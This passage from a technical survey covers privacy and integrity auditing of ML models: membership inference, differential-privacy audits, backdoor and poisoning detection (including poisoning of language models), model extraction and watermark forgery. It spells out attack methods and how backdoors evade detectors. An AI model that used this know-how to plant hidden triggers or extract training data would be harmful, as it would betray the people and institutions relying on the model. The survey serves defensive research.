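This prevents a bank from switching models after the test, provided that the bank makes its decisions through the protocol. The certificate covers group measures such as demographic parity and equalised odds, with a margin of error that depends on the number of records from each group. The protocol doesn't make the test itself any stronger, and a bank that knows the test records in advance could train a model to produce fair results on those records alone. Segal and colleagues propose altering the records at random before each test, but this works only if the alterations affect fair and unfair models differently.

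## Does a model reveal who was in its training data?

A bank can keep its model's weights secret and still leak customers' data through the model's predictions. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on than about similar new ones. In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has someone's record can use this difference to work out whether the model trained on it. Learning this can be harmful in itself. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on patients with a certain disease, where anyone whose record was in the training set has the disease.

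A useful model also reveals things about people outside its data. If it learns that a habit raises the risk of a disease, anyone can infer that a person with the habit is at higher risk. Shokri and colleagues exclude such inferences because no developer could prevent them without making the model useless. They study only the extra privacy risk that people take by letting a developer use their records.

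Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set. On tails, they draw a new record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record, with its right answer, and may query the model and draw other records from the population.
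4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

Random guessing wins half the time.

### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues' attacker trains imitations of the target, called *shadow models*, and studies how they treat their own training data:

1. The attacker collects data that resembles the target's training data. If none is available, they can generate records that the target classifies with high confidence.
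2. They train shadow models on parts of this data, with the same algorithm or online service that produced the target.
3. They query each shadow model with records it trained on and records it didn't, and label the outputs "in" or "out".
4. They train an *attack model* to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. They query the target with the record in question and give its output to the attack model.

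The researchers tried this on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shoppers' purchases. Half of the records they tested were members of the training data. The median precision, meaning the share of "member" guesses that were right, was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's in its default setting.

Some of the targets were easy to attack because they had *overfitted*, or learned their training data much better than the general pattern. One image classifier in the study classified only 20% of new pictures correctly, and the attack's median precision against it was 97%. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) showed that an attacker hardly needs shadow models to reach similar accuracy. Its attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on a record is below a threshold.

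### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on a better classifier, which got 92% of new CIFAR-10 pictures right. The attack correctly guessed whether a picture was in the training data about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be surest of membership, only 48% of the guesses were right. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all of them were right, so the attack could identify non-members with confidence, but not members.

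An attack can completely expose some people even if its overall accuracy is barely better than chance. For example, an attack that is always right about one person in a thousand, and guesses at random about everyone else, has an accuracy of 50.05%.

Researchers therefore report an attack's *true-positive rate* (TPR), the share of members it identifies, at a very low *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly flags as members. Suppose a hospital trained a model on 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents. An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% would flag 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so only 1.5% of the people it flagged would be members. With a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1%, it would flag 84 members and 99 non-members, so 46% would be members.

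### The likelihood-ratio attack

A low loss is weak evidence of membership because some records are easy for any model. Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, instead asks how models behave on this particular record with and without training on it:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of the data, so that half of them include the record.
2. For each one, they take the probability p that it gives to the right answer and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
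3. They fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the scores of the rest.
4. They compute the target's score and divide its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence of membership.

Suppose that, for one bank customer, the scores average 4 with the record and 1 without it, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. If the target's score is 3.5 (a probability of 97%), the ratio is e³, or about 20. For a second customer, the averages are 6 and 5.8, so a score of 6 (99.8%) gives a ratio of only 1.02. The loss attack would rate the second customer as more likely to be in the training data, even though that customer's score is almost as likely without the record as with it.

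The table compares LiRA with earlier attacks. One of them, by Long and colleagues, makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
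| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

Long and colleagues' attack has the lowest accuracy but identifies far more members than the two above it. LiRA used 256 shadow models here, each of which took about six minutes to train. The attacker can reuse them for every record. Later attacks do better still. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a TPR more than 25% higher than that of strong earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

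### Differential privacy

A model that resists every known attack may still fall to the next one. *Differential privacy*, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits all such attacks at once. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

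The definition applies whichever dataset has the extra record. When ε is 0.1, the record can make any result at most 1.105 times as likely, apart from δ, which allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published the record of one customer chosen at random from n would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n, so δ should be much smaller than 1/n.

The guarantee comes from random noise. Suppose a bank publishes how many of its customers defaulted, and one customer can change the count by at most 1. The *Laplace mechanism* adds noise so that the probability density of publishing y, when the true count is c, is

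(ε/2) × e^(−ε|y − c|).

If the count is 40 without one customer and 41 with them, the distances |y − 40| and |y − 41| differ by at most 1. The two densities therefore differ by a factor of at most e^ε for every y, and δ is 0.

For neural networks, developers mostly use *DP-SGD*, a variant of ordinary gradient training. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for each example in a random batch and *clips* it, shortening it to length C if it is longer. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation proportional to C. Clipping limits how much one person's data can change the weights, and the noise hides that change. Developers can use a proof to add up the leakage over all the steps and get a total ε. The noise also makes the model less accurate, often most for small groups.

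Nothing computed from a differentially private model can weaken its privacy guarantee. But the guarantee covers a single record, and for k records that belong together, such as a family's, ε grows to kε.

A large ε gives only a weak privacy guarantee. If an attacker starts with even odds and δ is 0, the chance of guessing membership correctly is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This bound is 73% for ε = 1, 98% for ε = 4 and 99.97% for ε = 8.

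### How an attack refutes a claimed ε

Let S be the set of models that would lead the attacker to guess "member". The chance of getting such a model when the record is in the data is the attack's TPR, and the chance when it isn't is the FPR. The definition then says that TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, or

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

An attack with a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 0.1% therefore shows that ε is at least ln(100), or about 4.6, when δ is negligible. A developer's claim that ε = 1 would be false, because the TPR could then be at most about 0.27% at that FPR. Running attacks to obtain such a lower bound on ε is called *privacy auditing*.

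The rates are estimates from a limited number of trials, and one lucky true positive with no false positives would give an infinite estimate of ε. Auditors therefore use a cautious lower limit for the TPR and a cautious upper limit for the FPR. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) calculates that even a perfect attack on 500 models trained with a record and 500 trained without it shows only that ε is at least 4.54, with 99% confidence, so an audit of that size could not refute a claim of ε = 8.

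### From short programs to neural networks

The first automatic detectors tested short programs such as the bank's count. Suppose the bank promises ε = 0.5 but adds only enough noise for ε = 1. The chance of publishing 41 or more is 50% if the true count is 41 and 18.4% if it is 40. The ratio is 2.72, which exceeds the limit of 1.65 for ε = 0.5.

*Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that automatically searches for such counterexamples. The tool runs a program many times on pairs of small inputs and picks the pair and the set of outputs that most strongly suggest a violation. It then tests them on fresh runs, because the strongest of many candidates may be due to chance. It found counterexamples for incorrect versions of well-known algorithms within seconds, but it can miss a violation that occurs with very small probability.

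*DP-Finder* (Bichsel, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) replaced the list of candidates with an optimiser that searches for the largest violation. For one algorithm with a proved ε of 0.1, it found a violation of ε = 0.099, so the proved bound could hardly be lowered. For another, with a proved ε of 0.45, it found nothing above 0.173. *CheckDP* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) analysed the program's code instead of sampling its outputs, and produced either a proof or a counterexample within 70 seconds for every algorithm tested.

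Neural networks are too complicated for this kind of code analysis and slow to train repeatedly. Ordinary membership attacks also gave very weak bounds for networks trained with DP-SGD. Jagielski and colleagues therefore inserted artificial records that were easy to detect. Clipping makes large gradients useless to an attacker, so they chose records that push the weights in a direction where the ordinary data varies least. For small networks with a proved ε of 4, trained on shoppers' purchases, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of 0.46, compared with 0.04 from a standard membership attack.

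The gap between 0.46 and 4 could mean that the proof was too pessimistic or that the attack was too weak. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) tested attackers with different powers. An attacker with all the powers that the standard proof assumes could learn nearly as much as the proof allows, so the proof can't be improved much without assuming a weaker attacker.

### An audit that found a bug

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the published code of Backpropagation Clipping, a new training method. The method's designers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

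The auditors added one mislabelled picture, with a checkerboard pattern in the corner, to the 60,000 training pictures. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it, and guessed "member" when a model's loss on the picture was below 2.64. This gave 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. After allowing for sampling error, they could be nearly certain that the TPR was above 4.491% and the FPR below 0.274%. Therefore

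ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) ≈ 2.79,

more than ten times the claimed value. The auditors estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

The fault was in the order of two operations. If a program clips each gradient to length C and then averages over a batch of B examples, one person can change the average by at most C/B, so noise proportional to C/B is enough. The faulty code divided by B before clipping, so one person could contribute up to C, but it still added noise for C/B. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's designers accepted the finding, and accuracy fell considerably once the noise was large enough.

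Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software. A black-box audit can detect such mistakes without showing where they are, so *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes grey-box tests that look inside privacy software to locate them.

### Auditing in one training run

Few developers could train a large model even twice for an audit. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to audit privacy with a single run. The auditor prepares many test records, called *canaries*, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip any they are unsure about. If the training algorithm satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε and δ = 0, the chance of reaching any given number of correct guesses is no higher than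 if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

If the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 800 are right, the estimate of ε is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Allowing for luck, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.25.

The researchers used 5,000 canaries to audit an image classifier. They assumed the auditor could see the weights after every step and insert arbitrary gradients. For proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

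One-run audits are cheap but less powerful. They can't use LiRA, for example, because it needs shadow models, as *Detectability without Interference* (2026) points out. Recent methods recover some of the lost power by using the fact that DP-SGD's noise is normally distributed. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) gives the formula

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR),

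where μ measures how far apart two bell curves must be to produce the attack's error rates. A TPR of 10% at an FPR of 0.1% gives μ = 1.81. For δ = 10⁻⁵, this corresponds to an ε of about 8.8, nearly twice the 4.6 that the simple formula gives. The larger figure is valid only if the leakage really follows this normal pattern. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), which also uses normal distributions, reached 63% to 84% of the proved ε in a single run and detected faulty code that earlier one-run audits missed. Another one-run audit, in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), detected the error of dividing by the batch size before clipping, which an earlier method missed when the claimed ε was larger.

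An audit gives a lower bound on ε and a proof gives an upper bound, so the true value lies between them. A stronger attack may raise the lower bound, and a better proof may reduce the upper one. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that proofs can lose precision when they convert between versions of differential privacy. Proofs may also assume that the attacker sees every intermediate model, even when the developer releases only the last. If the lower bound is above the upper one, as it was for Backpropagation Clipping, there is a mistake in the proof or the code. A low audit result alone doesn't show that a model is private, because differential privacy has to hold for every record and the auditor tried only some.

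### Texts in a language model

Researchers who attack a large language model that someone else trained often don't know exactly what was in its data. Several studies therefore treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as members of the training data and later texts as non-members, and reported an AUC of around 0.8. The AUC is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing would give 0.5.

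But old and new texts differ in other ways. A text that mentions a recent election can't have been in older data, and an attacker can see this without querying the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr found in 2024 that "blind" methods, which look only at the text, did better than the published attacks. When researchers instead split texts at random, as the membership game requires, the attacks were often barely better than guessing.

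Those attacks were weak and did not use shadow models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether stronger attacks would work. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters, on web text. They split the texts at random and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack.

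LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC was only 0.547 to 0.699 when models saw each text once and the amount of text was matched to the model's size. Repetition made the models more vulnerable. Training a small model twice on half of the text, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Larger models leaked more when the amount of text stayed fixed. Longer texts and texts seen late in training also tended to be easier to identify.

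The AUC is an average, so even when it is low, a few texts could still be easy to identify as training data. However, of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not. An outsider also couldn't afford to train 128 copies of a leading commercial model.

It is easier to tell whether a model trained on a whole collection than on a single text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift towards *dataset-level* attacks, which combine weak signals from many texts. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single texts, and an author compares the average score of 1,000 published articles with that of 1,000 similar unpublished ones. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves, the expected difference is about four standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The comparison fails if the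 unpublished articles differ in date or style. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) deals with the same problem in auditing models after their release. It compares ordinary audits, which randomly choose which records to include in training, to randomised medical trials, and its own method to an observational study, which has to correct for differences between the groups.

### Membership is not extraction

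In *extraction*, the attacker gets the model to reproduce training text word for word. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues extracted pieces of copyrighted books from openly available language models. Extraction is a more obvious harm than membership inference, but a text can be vulnerable to one and not the other.

Hayes and colleagues checked the 713 real members among LiRA's top 1,000 texts. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each and computed the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For the most exposed text, that chance was about one in 100,000. An attacker would need around 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it.

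The two results are compatible because small changes in confidence add up over a long text. If a model gives each token in a 50-token text a probability of 0.80, the chance of producing the whole text is 0.80⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. If it had not been trained on the text and gave each token 0.78, the chance would be about one in 250,000. Shadow models may reveal this difference, but extraction would be impractical either way. A model trained on many copies of a standard software licence may also reproduce it perfectly, even if one particular copy was not in its data.

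Differential privacy with a small ε limits both attacks, because nobody can extract a record that has hardly affected the model. For language models, developers have to decide what counts as one record. If each document is a record and the same private letter appears in ten of them, a guarantee of ε = 1 per document weakens to ε = 10 for the letter.

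## Can tests find backdoors, poisoned data or a stolen model?

An attacker who can add records to a model's training data, or who trains the model for someone else, can plant a backdoor in it. Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train its loan model. The contractor makes the model approve anyone whose details contain a secret pattern, perhaps in the last digits of several figures, and sells the pattern to applicants the bank would otherwise refuse. The bank tests the model on held-out applicants, none of whom has the pattern, and finds nothing wrong.

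Testing more random applicants wouldn't help, because they almost never contain a long enough trigger pattern. Searching small perturbation sets can also miss the backdoor, because a trigger may change a few features by a large amount, as a sticker on a road sign does.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the problem with a classifier of US road signs. They used *data poisoning*, adding pictures of stop signs with a sticker (the trigger) to the training data and labelling them as speed limits. The network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs but read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed limit. After they retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. Poisoning can be used for other ends, such as getting a model to discriminate even though it was trained to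 be fair, but backdoors are the hardest kind of poisoning to notice.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A trigger is a shortcut, one small change that sends almost any input to the same class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for such shortcuts in image classifiers, using the weights and some clean, correctly labelled pictures. For each class t, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. A picture x becomes

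x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ,

and gradient descent looks for the m and Δ that minimise

(average loss of x′ for class t) + λ × (sum of m over all pixels).

The first term pushes every picture into class t, and the second keeps the trigger small. The method adjusts λ until the trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures.

It then checks whether any class needs a much smaller trigger than the others. Suppose the ten triggers for a digit classifier have a median size of 80 pixels, and their median distance from 80 is 12. A class that needs only 20 pixels gets an anomaly index of

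(80 − 20) / (1.4826 × 12) ≈ 3.4,

where 1.4826 converts the median distance into the equivalent of a standard deviation. An index above 2 counts as suspicious.

All six backdoored models in the experiments scored above 3, and all six clean ones scored below 2. The reconstructed trigger also helps repair a model. After the researchers briefly retrained a traffic-sign classifier on correctly labelled pictures with the reconstructed trigger added, the original trigger's success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, though accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, from 96.5% to 92.9%.

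An attacker can evade tests that assume triggers are small and rare. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, a trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels no longer stood out. When more than eight of the 43 classes had separate triggers, those triggers didn't stand out either, because small triggers were no longer unusual. If a trigger works only on one class, such as stop signs, the tester has to search every pair of classes.

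### Finding the poisoned examples

A developer who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Two methods from 2018 do this using the outputs of the network's later layers. A backdoored network classifies both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed-limit signs, but for different reasons, so the outputs of its later layers differ.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, record the last hidden layer's outputs for every training example with a given label, reduce each example's outputs to ten numbers, and use these to split the examples into two groups. The algorithm makes two groups even when the data is clean, so the researchers then train a new network without one group and use it to classify the examples they left out. The new network mostly gives clean examples the label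 they already had, and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from.

When a tenth of the digits were poisoned, the grouping separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. The grouping made no mistakes on road signs or on film reviews with a secret signature at the end.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compute a score for each example instead:

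τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

R(x) is the list of outputs from a late layer for example x, R̄ is its average over the class, and v is the direction in which the class varies most. Poisoned examples grouped far from the average pull v towards them, so they get high scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as an attacker could plausibly have added, and retrains. In a class of 5,000 small pictures, 250 poisoned ones were enough to make a trigger work about 90% of the time. The removal step often eliminated all the poisoned pictures, and the retrained networks misclassified triggered pictures about as rarely as clean networks did.

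Both methods fail if the network's internal representations of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) designed such examples and ran the spectral test on sets of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The test flagged 135 pictures per set, but in most sets none of these were poisoned, while a random selection of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned pictures.

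### A contest between detectors

Most users download a finished model and never see its training data. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, therefore ran a programme called TrojAI to develop tests that need only the model. Research teams trained detectors on sets of clean and backdoored models, then submitted the detectors to evaluators, who ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

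*Weight analysis* trains a classifier to recognise tampering from a model's weights alone. Reordering a network's neurons rearranges the weights without changing the model's outputs, so some detectors sort the weights first. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the tester has many similar ones for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

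*Trigger inversion* reconstructs the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It takes far more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful approach. In 11 rounds on image and text models, detectors from a team led by Purdue University had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96 for telling backdoored models from clean ones. But another team's AUC was 0.61 in one of the same rounds, and the best AUC listed for detecting backdoors in a model that monitors network traffic was 0.71.

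As with membership inference, such figures are less reassuring when true cases are rare. A detector with an AUC of 0.92 could catch 84% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 16% of clean ones. If one in 1,000 public models had a backdoor, only about one in 190 flagged models would.

Some false alarms come from what the programme calls *natural trojans*. A clean model that has learned to associate cows with grass may react to a patch of grass much as a backdoored model reacts to its trigger. An attacker could exploit either reaction, so the alarm is still useful, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. Detectors were also sensitive to details such as how long a model had been trained. The final report concludes that removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

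### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the source of the bank contractor example, proves that some backdoors can evade every practical test. It gives two constructions, which defeat testers with different kinds of access.

The first works on any classifier and uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the model gives the contractor's answer, and otherwise it gives the original one. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference. A tester with the weights might notice the signature check, but couldn't find an input that activates it. The proof assumes only that secure signatures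 exist.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models: networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The contractor follows the agreed training algorithm exactly but draws the random weights from a rigged distribution. In one version, distinguishing these weights from properly drawn ones would require solving certain *lattice problems*, which are thought to be hard enough that cryptographers use them as a basis for encryption. The proof doesn't cover deep networks in which gradient descent changes every weight.

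This also limits robustness proofs. In a backdoored network of this kind, every input has a nearby version that gets the wrong answer, so a sound verifier can never certify the network at that distance. A fast, sound verifier that could certify the honest network would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. So no fast, sound verifier can certify the honest network, even if that network is perfectly robust.

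The bank might still disable a backdoor it can't detect. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the contractor used them. Or it could add noise to each applicant's data several times and average the answers, as in randomised smoothing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging removes the effect of small changes whatever the model contains, but a contractor who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that needs a larger change. Retraining is less dependable, since Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build any network so that further gradient descent doesn't alter it.

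In 2025, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues presented another way to remove backdoors, for problems where the right answer has a simple structure. If it is close to a linear function f, then for any random r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The bank can therefore work out the answer for a suspicious x from two random-looking inputs, which are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The contractor can't prevent this because it depends on the problem, not the model. However, few real tasks are known to be this simple.

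Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a different reply for attackers who can only poison data. Such an attack works only if a model can learn the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a bank that has never noticed an attack won't have. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or random numbers, as the contractor does.

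### Language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size they tested. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would be impractical for the largest datasets.

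The main experiments planted a simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. A subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code, might take more documents. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. A real attacker would have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

Such a backdoor is harder to find than one in an image classifier, because there is no short list of classes to check. The best TrojAI detector for language models, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce one fixed sentence, the sentence's first word makes each later word unusually likely, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if any of them leads to a sentence like this. Its AUC in the programme was 1.00.

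That result applies to fixed phrases that almost always trigger a fixed response. Evaluators also ran the top four detectors, which had all scored an AUC of 1.00, on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The worst of the four detectors did little better than guessing. Such a trigger may be good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Reese and colleagues warn that triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

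Work from 2026 has improved detection, but these limits remain. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20%. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models and recovered part of the trigger phrase for all of them from the weights, without running the models. When an attacker who knew the method disguised the relevant weights, it failed on all 16 models tested. In eight of those models the disguise was only random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

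A trigger may be easier to notice when somebody uses it. In TrojAI tests, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal outputs recognised triggered prompts with an average AUC of 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come later. These classifiers had trained on examples of the trigger, whereas the classifier in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) trains on one known backdoor and also detects others that were not in its training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that methods based on internal outputs did well on a simple trigger but worse on one that depended on context. Developers who can recognise a trigger may still not know how to disable it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), many internal features that reliably responded to a trigger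 made little difference when the researchers switched them off.

### Has someone copied the model?

An attacker can also steal a model by querying it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that this can be very easy when a service reports probabilities. The earlier loan model has the score s = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 and the approval probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A customer who knows the form of the model but not its three numbers can recover s from any reported probability, since s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Inputs of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give scores of −1, 3 and −3. The constant is therefore −1 and the weights are 3 + 1 = 4 and −3 + 1 = −2, so the customer can copy the whole model with three queries. Reporting only "yes" or "no" makes the attack slower but doesn't prevent it.

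Large networks have too many weights for this, so a thief usually trains an imitation on the original's answers. But a thief can still copy part of a network exactly. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI language models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20 in queries. That layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however many tokens there are, so an attacker who collects enough of them can work out h and then the layer. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

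An owner who suspects theft may have only query access to the other model. One kind of ownership test uses a *watermark*, a backdoor planted by the owner. Suppose the owner trains a ten-class image model to give random labels to 100 secret pictures. An unrelated model should match about ten of those labels, and the chance of it matching 30 or more is below one in ten million. But a thief who trains an imitation on ordinary pictures may not copy the watermark. *Fingerprints* avoid this problem by using traits the model already has, such as its answers near the boundary between two classes or its extra confidence on its own training data. Membership inference also exploits that extra confidence.

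The one-in-ten-million figure holds only if the owner chose the labels honestly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a dishonest accuser can choose adversarial examples that fool many independently trained models in the same way. An innocent company's model then gives the "secret" answers too. Their false claims passed common watermark and fingerprint tests, and also succeeded against a commercial image service from Amazon. Registering the evidence before the dispute doesn't prevent this, because the accuser can prepare the examples in advance. A court would need to check how the accuser produced the evidence, or have a neutral party choose the pictures and labels at random before the owner trains the model.

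## Can constraints be built into training, and do they hold on new data?

A bank whose loan model fails an audit can train a new one with the constraint built in. Adversarial training, certified training and DP-SGD do this for robustness and privacy. A limit on approval rates is harder to train for because no single training example can meet or violate it; it applies to all applicants together.

The developer starts from a constrained problem:

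choose the weights θ that minimise L(θ), subject to g(θ) ≤ 0.

L is the average loss and g measures the violation. For demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.05, g is the gap in approval rates minus 0.05. The *Lagrangian* combines the two by adding the violation to the loss, multiplied by a penalty λ that is never negative:

L(θ) + λ × g(θ).

This can be treated as a game between a *learner*, who picks θ to minimize the total, and a *penalty player*, who picks λ to maximize it. The penalty player gains by raising λ when the model breaks the limit (g > 0) and by lowering λ when the model meets the limit with room to spare (g < 0). At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, and the model has the lowest loss that the constraint allows.

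### Why ordinary training struggles with rates

Neural networks learn by following gradients, but the gradient of an approval rate is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. Suppose a model approves 120 of 500 purple applicants. A tiny change to its weights alters every score slightly, but the rate stays at 24% unless a score crosses zero, the threshold for approval. When one does, the rate jumps by 0.2 percentage points.

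A developer can replace the count of approvals with a function that has a slope, such as the *hinge* max(0, 1 + s) for an applicant with score s. The hinge is never lower than the true count, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, but it also depends on how high the scores are. If two green applicants score 3 and −3, their hinge values are 4 and 0, with an average of 2. If two purple applicants score 0.1 and −0.1, their values are 1.1 and 0.9, with an average of 1. The model approves half of each group, yet there is a large gap between the hinge averages, and training would adjust the model to reduce that gap.

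The game may also have no equilibrium. Suppose the learner can choose between model A, with an error rate of 10% and a gap of 0.20, and model B, with an error rate of 16% and no gap. With error as the loss and a limit of 0.05 on the gap, the totals are 0.10 + 0.15λ for A and 0.16 − 0.05λ for B. When λ is below 0.3, A has the lower total, so the learner chooses it. A breaks the limit, so the penalty player raises λ. Once λ is above 0.3, the learner switches to B, which meets the limit, so the penalty player lowers λ until the learner returns to A and the cycle repeats.

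If the problem were *convex*, or bowl-shaped, the learner could move gradually from A towards B and stop at a model with a gap of 0.05. But neural network losses aren't convex, and a network halfway between two good networks may be worse than both. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) gives an example with only two parameters in which the learner's best choice is at a corner of the allowed range whatever the penalties, and no corner meets the constraints.

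### A random mixture of models

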